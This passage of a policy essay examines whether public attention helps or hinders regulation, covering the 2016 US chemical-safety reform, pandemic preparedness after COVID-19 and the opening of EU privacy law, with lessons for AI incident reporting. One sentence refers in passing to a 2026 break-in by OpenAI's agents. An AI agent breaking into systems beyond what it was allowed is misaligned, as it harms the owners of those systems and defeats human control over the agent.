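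Both laws were also narrow and had the support of powerful businesses. AI advocates can propose narrow laws too, but they may find business support harder to get, because no AI company profits from incident reporting the way Honeywell and Chemours profit from selling new refrigerants. Insurers and companies that buy AI models are more likely allies. The ownership campaign also took twelve years from an early bill to enactment, and many AI safety advocates don't think they have that long.

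### Whether obscurity left the laws undefended

Few voters had heard of either law, but the refrigerant law kept effective defenders. The refrigerant associations went to court within weeks because their members had spent years preparing for the transition. States sued over ownership reporting 19 months after the first exemption. That law mainly benefits investigators and banks, while millions of small businesses had to do the paperwork. The difference seems to come from who benefits and who bears the burden, rather than from how well known the laws were. Well-known policies can also be undone, as when Republicans ended many of the clean-energy tax credits.

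How the laws were drafted also affected whether they lasted. Congress wrote the HFC schedule into the statute, and it has survived an unfriendly administration, while the EPA has loosened limits that it set itself. The ownership law let the Treasury grant exemptions, and the Treasury exempted nearly everyone. According to Peters and Hogwood, having an agency and a database should have protected the law, but the agency answered to a secretary who wanted the reporting to stop.

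Like the ownership law, an AI incident-reporting law would require companies to file confidential reports for officials to use. But it would cover only a handful of large developers, so opponents couldn't easily present it as a burden on small businesses. Its sponsors could also specify the covered companies and the reporting duty in the statute, and not let an agency exempt whole classes of developers.

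### Successes chosen after the fact

Yglesias and Bazelon found their examples by looking at laws that had passed. This leaves out the bills that failed with little public attention, which are much harder to remember. In the Washington lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues, policy did not change on most of the least prominent issues.

Whether the ownership bill counts as a success depends on when it is judged. It was introduced in 2008, and six Congresses ended without passing it before the seventh did. Anyone studying it in 2015 would have called it a quiet failure, but in 2021 it was a quiet success. By late 2026 it hardly applied to American companies. The refrigerant bill also looked like a failure in the spring of 2020.

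Culpepper's takeover cases have a different bias. He chose a subject that the public rarely notices and found that managers won in all four countries, so those cases alone can't show whether managers would have lost if the public had paid more attention. A fairer test of quiet lawmaking would include every provision that members tried to attach to the defense bill in a given year, even the ones that failed, and check ten years later which were still in force.

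## Chemical safety reform in the United States

In June 2016, four years before the refrigerant law, Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals, after more than a decade of effort. As with refrigerants, differing state rules had helped persuade the industry to accept federal regulation. The public was alarmed about particular chemicals, but lobbyists and senators negotiated the bill with little notice from voters, so both sides of the debate about public attention can cite this case.

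### The 1976 law and the asbestos ruling

The original act, passed in 1976, gave the EPA power over chemicals that other environmental laws didn't cover. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the agency but didn't have to produce new safety data, and it could go ahead after 90 days unless the agency objected. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 law and later ran the EPA's chemicals office, told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that 80 percent of new chemicals between 1976 and 2016 reached the market without a formal safety review (*A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft*, 2026). Sometimes the EPA was fairly confident about the chemical, and sometimes the 90 days ran out.

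The rules for older chemicals were weaker still. About 60,000 were already in use when the act passed, and it didn't require the EPA to review any of them. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Second Act for Risk-Based Chemicals Regulation*, the agency needed information about a chemical before it could order tests, but often needed the tests to get that information. If it did find an "unreasonable risk", which meant weighing harm to health against economic costs, it had to choose the "least burdensome" regulation that would address it.

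In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos. According to Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026), in *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished*, the court accepted that asbestos was hazardous but ruled that the agency hadn't adequately considered milder measures such as warning labels or partial bans. The court interpreted the law's "least burdensome" requirement as a duty to compare the costs and benefits of "each regulatory option".

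Suppose the EPA wanted to regulate five asbestos products, and could leave each one alone, require a label, restrict it or ban it. That gives 4⁵, or 1,024, possible combinations. Even if a court didn't require the agency to study every one, a manufacturer that sued could probably find a milder combination that the agency hadn't studied.

The EPA never appealed, and its reviews of older chemicals almost stopped. The law stayed in force, but two words in it had made much of it useless. David Goldston of the Natural Resources Defense Council writes in *Not ’Til the Fat Lady Sings*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the ruling made it nearly impossible to defend any chemical regulation in court. By Marrapese and colleagues' count, the agency issued one enforceable rule on an existing chemical under its main regulatory power in 40 years, and that was in 1978.

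### Why reform bills failed for years

Richard Denison worked on the reform for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an environmental group. *Why passage of the Lautenberg Act is a really big deal* (Denison, 2016) traces the reform to conversations that the staff of Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, convened in 2004. The first bill, the Kids-Safe Chemicals Act of 2005, was 35 pages long. Denison calls it a "message" bill, meant mainly to show that somebody in Congress was interested. Members introduced another reform bill nearly every year from 2008 to 2013. Democrats and advocacy groups supported these bills, Republicans and the chemical industry opposed them, and none made progress.

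The parties split even though few people were paying attention, so obscurity wasn't enough to produce a bipartisan deal while one side preferred no bill.

Culleen (2010), an industry lawyer, wrote in *Has the Chemical-Regulatory Reform Freight Train Been Derailed?* that reform had gained momentum from the 2008 election and from new rules in the states and Europe. He warned that the coming midterm elections and the "unbridled enthusiasm" of advocacy groups could still stop it. Bergeson (2012), in *TSCA Reform*, found that most people agreed reform was overdue but few agreed on what to change.

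### Pressure from states, stores and Europe

States had started acting without Congress. Between 2003 and 2011, 18 of them passed 71 chemical safety bills. Washington State, for example, banned lead and cadmium in children's jewelry. News reports about flame retardants in crib mattresses and bisphenol A, a plastics chemical, in baby bottles drew public attention to the state campaigns, and shoppers pressed large retailers to stop selling products containing certain chemicals. Meanwhile, the European Union had adopted a more active system of chemical regulation.

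The industry had liked a weak EPA, but the weakness now hurt chemical companies when their products came under attack. Goldston points out that a drug company in that position can say that the Food and Drug Administration approved its product. Chemical companies had no comparable approval to cite. Denison dates the change in the industry's position to 2009, when the industry began to say that it wanted the law "modernized".

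The chemical industry kept fighting state laws. Greene's *In new battleground over toxic reform, American Chemistry Council targets the states* describes how the industry's main trade association, which spent about $100 million a year on advocacy, worked against a Connecticut bill on chemicals in children's products. But beating such bills one at a time was expensive, and a federal law could limit all the states at once.

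Rothenberg (2018), in *Policy Success in an Age of Gridlock*, attributes the reform mainly to a change in the status quo, brought about by regulation abroad and in the United States, and to outside pressure on business. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a federal system would cost a chemical company $5 million. In 2005, with few state laws and little pressure from retailers, having no federal system costs the company $2 million, so it opposes the bill. By 2015 it has to follow a dozen state laws and has lost some large customers, so having no federal system costs it $8 million. It now supports the same bill, though it dislikes regulation as much as before.

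The industry may instead have started negotiating because it expected a law anyway, since Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2009. But companies kept negotiating after Republicans won the House in 2010, when they could have gone back to blocking legislation. This suggests that the state laws and lost customers mattered more than who controlled Congress. One case can't settle the question, and state laws, European rules and retailers' bans all arrived in the same years, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

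### From the 2013 draft to the signing

The breakthrough came when Lautenberg negotiated a draft with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican and an ally of the chemical industry. The draft became public in May 2013, less than two weeks before Lautenberg died. Goldston says it is still unclear how the talks began and who knew what was in the text.

He thinks the draft was even weaker than the 1976 law. It would have let the EPA label a chemical "low priority" after almost no scientific review. Nobody could have challenged the label in court, and states could not have regulated the chemical afterward. The Hill's opinion article *Toxic chemicals bill trumps state rights* (2013) added that the draft lacked the deadlines for EPA action that environmental groups and government auditors had long asked for. Culpepper's theory predicts roughly this outcome when a few people write a technical text in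 private and one of them is close to the industry.

The draft improved over the next three years. The main coalition of environmental and health groups rejected it but agreed to talk, while EDF supported it. Senator Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, took over Lautenberg's role. The New York Times described him as low-key and reported that people on both sides credited him with the result. According to Denison, senators signed on one after another in exchange for stronger provisions, until the Senate bill had 60 cosponsors.

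The House passed its own, narrower bill in June 2015 by 398 votes to 1. The Senate passed its version without objection that December. The House approved a combined text by 403 to 12 in May 2016, the Senate then passed it by voice vote, and President Obama signed it on June 22, 2016. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Legislative history of chemicals policy reform* gives the dates after June 2015.

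Culpepper could explain why the bill got stricter while few voters were watching, although this looks like evidence against his argument. States and retailers pressured the industry for the whole three years, much as a planned ballot measure later pressured companies during talks over California's privacy law. The case fits the prediction that quiet negotiations produce stronger rules when advocates have a credible alternative.

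### Whether the public was watching

Accounts of the reform differ on how much attention it got. Goldberg (2016) writes in *Are Federal Agencies Putting Science Over Fear-Mongering?* that it "slipped through Congress under the political radar". Denison stresses rising public demand for safer chemicals and the industry's fear of losing people's confidence. Neither offers a poll showing how much voters cared.

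The two accounts are compatible because people could worry about a chemical without following the bill. Parents needed to know only that some baby bottles contained bisphenol A, and they could buy another brand. To follow the bill, they would have had to know when a federal review suspends a state's power to act, and very few people can have known that. The Senate passed the final text in a presidential election year without recording individual votes, which suggests that neither party expected to campaign on it.

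Specialists, however, followed every draft. Rothenberg's bibliography includes more than a dozen stories from trade publications such as Inside EPA and Greenwire. The bill got little public attention, but it was not hidden from anyone with a stake in it, including the environmental groups.

Chemical safety probably fell well short of becoming a major election issue. Public attention to it worked partly by putting pressure on retailers. A politician can usually ignore a concern that 5 percent of voters share, but a retailer may drop a product to keep 5 percent of its customers, especially if it can sell them a substitute. Advocates of AI regulation would find it harder to use customer pressure, because people choosing a chatbot can't easily tell which developers report their accidents, and they have few frontier developers to switch to.

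### What each side got

The reform's central compromise gave the EPA more power over chemicals and the states less. The same kind of compromise comes up in disputes over federal preemption of state AI laws.

| | 1976 law | 2013 draft | 2016 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals** | None | None that a court could enforce | Enforceable in court |
| **Cost, when judging whether a chemical is safe** | Weighed against health | Largely excluded | Excluded |
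| **"Low priority" label** | Did not exist | Needs almost no review, can't be challenged, blocks state action | Needs evidence, can be challenged, doesn't block state action |
| **State bans after the EPA has acted** | Allowed | Heavily restricted | Mostly blocked |

Under the 2016 law, the EPA decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk by looking only at health and the environment, with particular attention to vulnerable people such as children and pregnant women. The agency considers cost afterward, when it chooses among possible restrictions, and its choice must eliminate the unreasonable risk. It needs to compare only a limited number of alternatives, which removes the obstacle that the asbestos ruling created. The law also required the EPA to have 30 risk assessments under way within three and a half years. Smaller parties made gains too, including animal welfare groups, which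 won a duty to reduce animal testing.

The limits on states were the last issue the negotiators settled. Once the EPA has regulated a chemical or declared it safe, states can't take most actions on it themselves. They also have to wait during part of the EPA's review. If Minnesota wanted to ban a solvent that the agency had just begun to examine, it might have to wait because federal officials suspected that the solvent was dangerous. Goldston calls this perverse and apparently unprecedented. Denison replies that the law keeps older state restrictions in force, leaves states free to take many kinds of action and lets them apply for waivers.

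Companies also gained the power to nominate up to half of the existing chemicals that the EPA reviews, if they pay for the reviews. A company might nominate its own chemical because a favorable finding would protect it from state bans. Goldston says the provision lets the industry take over an agency's priorities and offers the public nothing in return.

Earlier versions of the bill exempted replacement parts that companies had already manufactured when a restriction took effect, so that they could use up their stock. The final law exempts parts already "designed" by then, so a carmaker can go on producing an old part with a restricted chemical for years. Aircraft and car manufacturers benefited most from this concession, and hardly any voter would have noticed the one-word change.

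### Whether it was a good bargain

Denison calls the law an enormous improvement in every major respect and says everyone got something in each major section, though no one got everything. His group had backed the effort since the flawed 2013 draft, so he was partly judging his own work.

The legal scholar Rena Steinzor (2015) sharply criticized the bill in *House Bipartisanship Throws Up Pitifully Weak Toxic Chemicals Control Act Bill*, written just after the House passed it 398 to 1. She argued that celebrating any bipartisan bill, whatever it contained, was as dangerous as gridlock. The House bill required the EPA to review at least ten chemicals a year, and more than 85,000 were on the market. At the minimum rate, reviewing them all would take 8,500 years. Her point about the pace was fair, but that figure exaggerates the problem because the agency later found that only about half of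 the chemicals on its list were in use, and many of those wouldn't need a full review.

She also predicted that the industry would support the reform only if Congress restrained the states, and the industry did get those restraints. She feared a "race to the bottom" when the two chambers merged their bills. That mostly didn't happen, since the negotiators adopted the Senate's more comprehensive approach and, as Goldston acknowledges, dropped some of the worst parts of the 2013 draft.

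Goldston thought the final law could bring real advances, but that it left too many terms for the EPA and the courts to define. He also complained that critics of a bipartisan bill were treated as though they had killed "the last unicorn". If he is right, bipartisanship can shield a bill's contents from scrutiny even when the bill makes the news. Watnick (2019) noted that industry groups welcomed the law more warmly than consumer and public advocates did.

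The reform made the federal rules much stronger but weakened the states' powers. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the EPA does. If the agency is slow, states remain fairly free to regulate, because the broadest limits on them apply only after it has finished its work on a chemical. The worst case for advocates is an agency that quickly declares dangerous chemicals safe.

### What the law had produced by 2026

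So far the EPA has been slow. Marrapese and colleagues, lawyers at a firm in Washington, count ten existing chemicals the agency has regulated since 2016, five through the main process and five through a faster one for chemicals that persist and build up in the body. The rule on trichloroethylene, a solvent, prohibits 52 of its 54 uses. Another 42 existing chemicals are under review. The agency has also restricted, prohibited, or caused companies to withdraw about two-thirds of the new chemicals they have submitted.

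Five rules is a large increase from one in 40 years, but it still amounts to one chemical every two years through the main process, and all five are being fought over in court. Marrapese and colleagues add that the limits on states, which the industry had badly wanted, have "yet to materialize."

Freedhoff testified that the EPA has never had the resources to meet its deadlines. By March 2026, about a quarter of its staff had left within a year, including a third of the lawyers who worked on chemical safety. A judge can order the agency to meet a deadline, but the order doesn't provide more toxicologists to do the work.

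The law has lasted in the sense that Congress hasn't weakened its main provisions in ten years, but the EPA's interpretation of it has been less stable. In 2024 the EPA decided to judge each chemical as a whole, to include all its identifiable uses, and not to assume that workers have protective equipment. In September 2025, under a new president, it proposed to reverse all three decisions. None of these changes requires a vote in Congress. The Treasury didn't need one either when it exempted nearly every company from the ownership law, which was a much bigger change.

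In a 2018 study, Rothenberg found that the first Trump administration did not attack chemical regulation the way it attacked other environmental programs, and he thought the pressures that produced the law also affected how officials carried it out. The second Trump administration may be a harder test. The Environmental Defense Fund warns in *How our bedrock chemical safety law, the Lautenberg Act, protects us* that the progress is now at risk. At the March hearing, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who took part in the 2016 talks, said that people from the chemical industry were running the EPA's chemicals office.

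Votes on chemicals have become more partisan as well. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to prevent another delay to a rule that makes manufacturers report on PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals". Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican to support the attempt (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

### Why a second revision is harder

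The 2016 law let the EPA charge companies fees for ten years to cover up to a quarter of the program's costs. Congress therefore had to revisit the law in 2026, and Republicans in both chambers proposed broader changes along with renewing the fees. Borst (2026), in *TSCA fix in partisan limbo ahead of Senate hearing*, wrote that people had expected the Senate draft to be bipartisan, but it came out without the leading Democrats on it.

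Much of the dispute is about another phrase in the draft, which would let the EPA restrict a new chemical only if it was "more likely than not" to present an unreasonable risk. Senator Alex Padilla of California objected that the agency then couldn't act on a chemical with a 45 percent chance of causing cancer in pregnant women. Richard Engler, who testified for a group that seeks changes to the program, answered that the EPA now wants about 99 percent confidence before it lets a chemical through without restrictions. He said companies were taking new products to other countries as a result.

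Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers’ Latest Effort to Revise Chemical Law Lacks Consensus* (2026) reported far less agreement than ten years earlier, probably because only industry now wants to revise the law. In 2016 environmental groups wanted to fix a federal law that barely worked, and companies wanted relief from a growing number of state laws. Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) describes many changes that industry wants, while some environmental groups say that agencies and courts are still in the early stages of working out the 2016 changes. These groups would rather keep the current law than reopen it with an EPA they don't trust. In August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

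The defenders have succeeded so far. Bergeson (2026) reported in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* that, with the midterm elections approaching, Congress postponed the amendments and extended the fees only until December 11, 2026. Democrats then won both chambers. Aidala (2026) writes in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress may still renew the fees but probably won't change much else. There is little sign that public attention blocked the amendments. The defenders needed only enough senators to withhold their consent until time ran out, whereas the reformers of 2016 had needed eleven years from their first bill and the help of the industry they wanted to regulate.

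## Pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

The campaign for chemical reform drew on news about baby bottles and crib mattresses. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans and shut schools and businesses across the country. If disasters that everyone notices lead to better prevention rules, we would expect Congress to have done much more about pandemics after 2020 than before.

### Laws that followed smaller disasters

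Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2006. The act put the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in charge of the federal medical response to emergencies. It also created BARDA, an agency that helps companies develop and manufacture vaccines and treatments for outbreaks and attacks.

Earlier disasters had helped produce the act. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), from the federal preparedness office ASPR, reports that some medical teams waited at staging areas on September 11, 2001, because nobody had told them where to go. Hurricane Katrina exposed more problems in 2005. Fear of a bird flu pandemic that year also prompted reviews, which found state and local health departments unprepared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025).

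Congress renewed the act in 2013 and 2019, each time expanding it in response to recent outbreaks. The 2013 version added provisions on children's medical needs because the H1N1 flu had mostly affected children, and the 2019 version added infectious disease programs after Ebola and Zika. Pink Sheet's *Biodefense Bill Moving In Senate* reported that a Senate committee approved the second renewal by 22 votes to 1. The outbreaks were front-page news, but probably few voters followed the bills.

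Money for preparedness was harder to get between outbreaks. Reiling (2026), who works for a coalition that promotes global health research, writes that funding for countermeasures against new diseases has come mainly from emergency bills passed after crises such as Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. BARDA and its partners estimate that this work needs $775 million, but it has no dedicated, predictable budget. So attention brought in money before 2020, but mostly for the outbreak that legislators had just seen.

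### A $65 billion plan

In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. The plan covered faster vaccines, cheap home tests, early warning, protective equipment and laboratory safety. Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, compared it to the Apollo program. He cited an estimate that COVID-19 had cost the United States about $16 trillion, counting deaths and illness as well as lost output (White House, *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, 2021).

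By that estimate, the plan was cheap. If there was a 10 percent chance of another equally costly pandemic while the plan was in effect, the expected damage would be $1.6 trillion. The plan would pay for itself if it reduced that damage by about 4 percent.

NY1 (2021) reported that the administration had first asked for $30 billion over four years. By September it wanted an initial $15 to $20 billion, at least $15 billion of it from a $3.5 trillion budget bill then before Congress. Lander said he was "very optimistic" about getting the money. The bill shrank over the next year, and the law that came out of it in August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, included no money for the plan.

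Democrats could have funded preparedness without Republican votes, because they controlled the White House and both chambers, and the Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind with a simple majority. But they could lose almost no votes of their own, and preparedness competed with childcare, climate policy and the party's other goals. Public awareness of pandemics didn't make prevention a first priority when the bill had to shrink.

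Congress struggled to fund even the ongoing response to COVID-19. In March 2022 the White House asked for $22.5 billion, which negotiators cut to $15.6 billion and then to nothing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Congress cuts COVID-19 funds loose from $1.5T spending package*. Republicans didn't want to approve new money until agencies had spent what they already had. Negotiators offered to take back unspent funds meant for states, but House Democrats objected because states had already made plans for $7 billion of it, as The New Republic reported. More public concern about the virus might not have settled the disagreement, because it was about who should pay.

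### What Congress passed in December 2022

Congress did pass one broad reform, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, written by Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican. It drew on ideas from 41 bills and 35 senators. In *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*, Sekar (2023) calls it the first set of wide-ranging preparedness reforms since the pandemic began. The act created a White House office to coordinate pandemic policy and made the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) subject to Senate confirmation. It also dealt with health data, stockpiles, drug shortages and laboratory safety.

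Like the refrigerant and company ownership laws, it passed inside a much larger bill, a $1.7 trillion spending package. The Senate approved the package by 68 votes to 29 and the House by 225 to 201, according to the AAMC, an association of medical schools. Again, the margins are weak evidence of support for the provisions themselves.

Negotiators left out the most visible part of the bill, an independent task force modeled on the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. Congressional leaders from both parties would have appointed its members, and it would have examined the origin of the virus as well as the federal, state and local response. The Senate health committee had backed the proposal 20 to 2. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why does Biden oppose a pandemic commission?* cites a New York Times report that the White House was privately resisting the proposal.

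The commission may have failed for several reasons. Another opinion article, The Hill's *In lieu of a COVID Commission, a new report exposes CDC failures*, suggests that earlier commissions had studied events that were over, while COVID-19 was still going on. Burr himself had once asked why Congress should give outsiders "something that's part of our job", according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for 9/11-Style Pandemic Commission Boosted by Survivors*. Partisan investigations were also under way in both chambers, according to The Hill's *Spending bill would revamp pandemic response, Medicaid funding*. After a famous disaster, both parties can gain from an investigation but have reason to fear one they don't control. That may be why the commission failed while the sections on data and stockpiles, which could embarrass hardly anyone, passed.

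*The Public Health Fixes That Missed the Omnibus*, by the health law scholar Mello and colleagues, argues that the law met several urgent needs but only narrowly addressed some of what determines the country's preparedness. The law also provided no major new money for the COVID-19 response.

### The preparedness act expires

The PREVENT Pandemics Act mostly left the expiration dates in the 2006 act unchanged, and many of them fell in September 2023. Congress had renewed the 2006 act twice after smaller outbreaks, but it missed this deadline and still hadn't passed a full renewal by early December 2026.

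The lapse did less damage than it might seem, because most of the expired provisions authorized spending, and Congress can keep funding a program without an authorization. It continued to fund several of the programs, including the main grants to hospitals and state health departments. The act had also lapsed before. As Peters and Hogwood would expect, BARDA and the grant programs have outlasted the burst of attention that led to the act.

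Some legal powers do end on a fixed date, and Congress has extended seven of these for short periods. They currently expire on December 31, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026). One lets the government hire extra disaster medical staff directly in an emergency. Another exempts companies from antitrust law when they meet with officials to plan the development of emergency medical products. Companies probably find it harder to plan around a power that may end in a few months.

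COVID-19 politics contributed to the delay. In 2023 Rep. Chip Roy and other members of the conservative House Freedom Caucus opposed a renewal unless it came with lower spending, a commission on vaccine liability and the release of COVID-19 data. But Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023) also describes a more ordinary dispute over drug shortages, which Democrats wanted the bill to address and the Republican chair of the House committee wanted to handle separately.

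A funding package in December 2024 initially included a renewal. Donald Trump, then president-elect, and Elon Musk attacked the package of more than 1,500 pages on social media, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Spending Patch Averts Shutdown, Has No PBM Measures* (2024). Congress then passed a much shorter one without the renewal. Healthcare Dive reported that Trump and Musk objected to the cost of the whole package, so the renewal seems to have been dropped by accident. Passing measures inside a larger bill had worked in 2020 and 2022, but this method can fail when someone draws public attention to the larger bill.

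Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, written for the association of state health officials, blames the slow progress on the bill's size and Congress's other priorities. This is a fair alternative to blaming COVID-19 politics, though the earlier renewals were long bills too. One House member from each party introduced a new version on November 24, 2026 (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). That left the outgoing Congress about six weeks to pass it.

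### States that limited health powers

State legislatures acted faster, mostly to limit public health authority. At least 30 states had passed such laws since 2020, nearly all under Republican legislatures, according to a March 2023 Washington Post count quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Restrictions on state public health authorities* (2023).

Other counts differ because they measure different things. In September 2021, KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic* found that at least 26 states had laws permanently weakening public health powers. The Center for Public Health Law Research (2022) used a narrower category and counted 21 states that had limited emergency orders since January 2021.

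The laws affect more than COVID-19. Ohio officials can no longer quarantine people who may have been exposed to a disease but have not been diagnosed. Axios' *COVID's legacy* (2025) found that this limit was still in force. The Washington Post's *Covid backlash hobbles public health and future pandemic response* reports that a child with measles visited a mall in Columbus before showing symptoms. The city's health commissioner could previously order people with suspected infections to stay home, and she said she had also lost the power to close a restaurant with a hepatitis A outbreak.

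Supporters of the new limits had a serious argument that legislators should have a say in emergencies lasting months, since unelected officials had closed schools and churches for that long. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's COVID-19 response under Trump, agreed that health officials deserved the backlash "to some extent", citing early mistakes by the CDC.

Organized groups supported the angry voters. In the summer of 2020 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, hosted a forum on how legislatures could limit governors' shutdown powers. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with corporate backing, promoted a model bill that seems to have inspired dozens of others. Health officials were busy with the vaccination campaign and had little time to oppose the bills. North Dakota had no health director to argue against its bills, because three had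 resigned in 2020. Schattschneider advises the losing side in a conflict to bring in more people, but here most of the people who joined opposed the health officials.

The backlash also had limits. *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* (Briggs, Platt and Zellers, 2024) counted 1,531 state bills on emergency health powers between January 2021 and May 2022. Most would have restricted health measures, but only 191 of the 1,531 bills became law. In early 2023, legislators introduced 196 bills on school vaccination requirements and on who may give vaccines. Eleven passed, eight of which let more kinds of health workers give vaccines.

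### Party identity and health measures

Republicans and Democrats came to see the disease itself differently. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined smartphone location data with 13,334 survey responses collected between April 2020 and February 2021. The gap between the parties in behavior and beliefs lasted throughout that period, even among people at higher risk of dying, who had the most to lose from being wrong.

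*Prevention is political* found in a nationally representative sample that party affiliation predicted how dangerous people thought the virus was and how many precautions they took. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of 6,383 adults, found that party predicted support for restrictions better than lost work or wages did. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, found that all four studies of vaccination had at least some results that linked greater polarization to less vaccination or less willingness to be vaccinated.

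This is good evidence of polarization but not of its cause. Party leaders gave their voters different messages about the virus in a presidential election year, and people in Republican and Democratic areas differed in many other ways. None of these studies could compare COVID-19 with an equally deadly disease that got less attention, because there was no such disease.

Some health measures were popular despite polarization. A 2021 Monmouth University poll, cited by the Washington Post, found majority support for mask mandates and social distancing in both Republican and Democratic states. The legislators who banned mandates may have been responding to a minority who cared more about the issue, as Kustov and Dennison argue politicians do on gun control.

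### Attention, lockdowns, cost and party control

During COVID-19, public attention, lockdowns, huge spending and a change of president all came within about a year of each other, so nobody can measure the effect of attention alone, though some comparisons help to estimate it.

Cost explains a good deal at the federal level. Under the same Democratic majorities, Congress passed a fairly cheap reorganization but failed to fund a more expensive plan. Both concerned the same disaster, and voters had heard equally little about the details of either.

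Lockdowns explain more of what happened in the states. Of the 191 laws that Briggs and colleagues counted, 163 regulated particular measures such as mask and vaccine rules. In Indiana, Republican legislators objected to taking orders from health officials but were still willing to pay for more public health. They overrode the governor's veto to let county commissioners review health orders, but in 2023 they also updated the public health system and increased its funding, following the advice of a commission that the governor had set up during the pandemic.

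The Ebola and Zika outbreaks suggest the same thing. Both drew heavy news coverage without closing American schools or businesses, and Congress later renewed the preparedness act. The comparison with COVID-19 is rough because both emergencies were much smaller and shorter.

Party control determined where the backlash became law, since nearly all the states in the Washington Post's count had Republican legislatures. But party control can't explain why a Democratic Congress didn't approve the $15 billion.

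An AI disaster might therefore turn out better for AI regulators than COVID-19 did for public health officials, if the response mainly burdened a few developers. It could turn out just as badly if officials had to shut down services that millions of people use every day. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a poor test of this because it put no burden on ordinary people.

Judged by the four outcomes, the attention had mixed results for people who wanted more preparedness. They got one broad law, but it left out the commission and the plan's funding. The older act's programs have continued on temporary funding, though the Trump administration's 2026 budget proposed eliminating some of them. The other side had the most success at blocking measures. Besides the state laws, Republican attorneys general defeated a federal rule requiring workers to be vaccinated or tested, and a single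 judge in Florida ended the CDC's mask requirement for travelers. These cases support the prediction that public campaigns are better at stopping measures than at passing them, at least when the measure tells people what to do.

### Risky pathogen research and synthetic DNA

Two technical rules come closer to what AI safety advocates want. One concerns experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, and the other companies that make DNA to order, which can check whether an order includes part of a dangerous virus.

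The pandemic made the first subject famous, because people argued over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Under a policy from 2017, HHS gives extra review to research it funds if scientists can "reasonably" anticipate that the work will create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen likely to be both:

- highly transmissible, and capable of spreading widely and uncontrollably among people; and
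- highly virulent, and likely to cause significant illness or death.

In January 2023, government auditors recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" so that officials would apply it consistently. A scientist who expected a 5 percent chance of creating such a pathogen couldn't tell from the phrase alone whether to send the proposal for review. Like "least burdensome" in the old chemicals law, the phrase had important consequences, but few voters had ever read it.

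The review also covered only research funded by HHS, so a company that enhanced a pathogen with its own money didn't need it. The auditors had asked HHS in 2009 to name someone to assess the risks of unsupervised private research, and in 2023 they had to ask again. An advisory board on biosecurity also recommended equivalent oversight for private work. After three years of argument about laboratory leaks, the gap remained, though specialists had known about it for well over a decade.

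Screening of synthetic DNA orders got little public attention and ended up with a similar gap. Federal guidance from 2010 was voluntary. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a 2024 framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, but the framework didn't bind private customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and a 2024 policy on risky pathogen research within 120 days.

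The rules for pathogen research, the famous subject, and DNA screening, the obscure one, both depended on conditions that one president attached to research funding and the next could rewrite. Two rules are a small sample, and they differ in more than fame. Researchers may resist reviews that delay their experiments, whereas a DNA company that already screens its orders would gain if its competitors had to do the same. Still, if public attention alone produced firmer rules, those for pathogen research should have been much firmer than those for DNA screening.

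The PREVENT Pandemics Act tightened one reporting rule. Federal law already regulated anyone, public or private, who holds pathogens and toxins on an official list. Under the 2022 act, when a laboratory reports the release, loss or theft of a listed agent, officials must notify congressional committees within 72 hours and send an update within 14 days, even if nobody was hurt. California's law makes the theft of a frontier model's weights reportable only after a death or injury. The stricter federal rule passed as one section of a spending bill, while the public arguments over the pandemic were mostly about masks, schools and vaccines.

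## Data privacy in Europe, California and Congress

The European Union, California and the US Congress have all tried to regulate what companies such as Google and Facebook do with personal data. They were dealing with largely the same companies, and the scandals that drew attention to those companies were news in both Europe and the United States. The EU and California passed general privacy laws. Congress came close to passing one in 2022 but has since moved further from doing so.

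### A strict European draft and 3,000 amendments

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012 to replace a law from 1995. The draft tightened the rules on consent and let regulators fine a company up to 2 percent of its worldwide revenue. It would apply directly in every member country and so displace many national rules, much as federal preemption displaces state laws in the United States.

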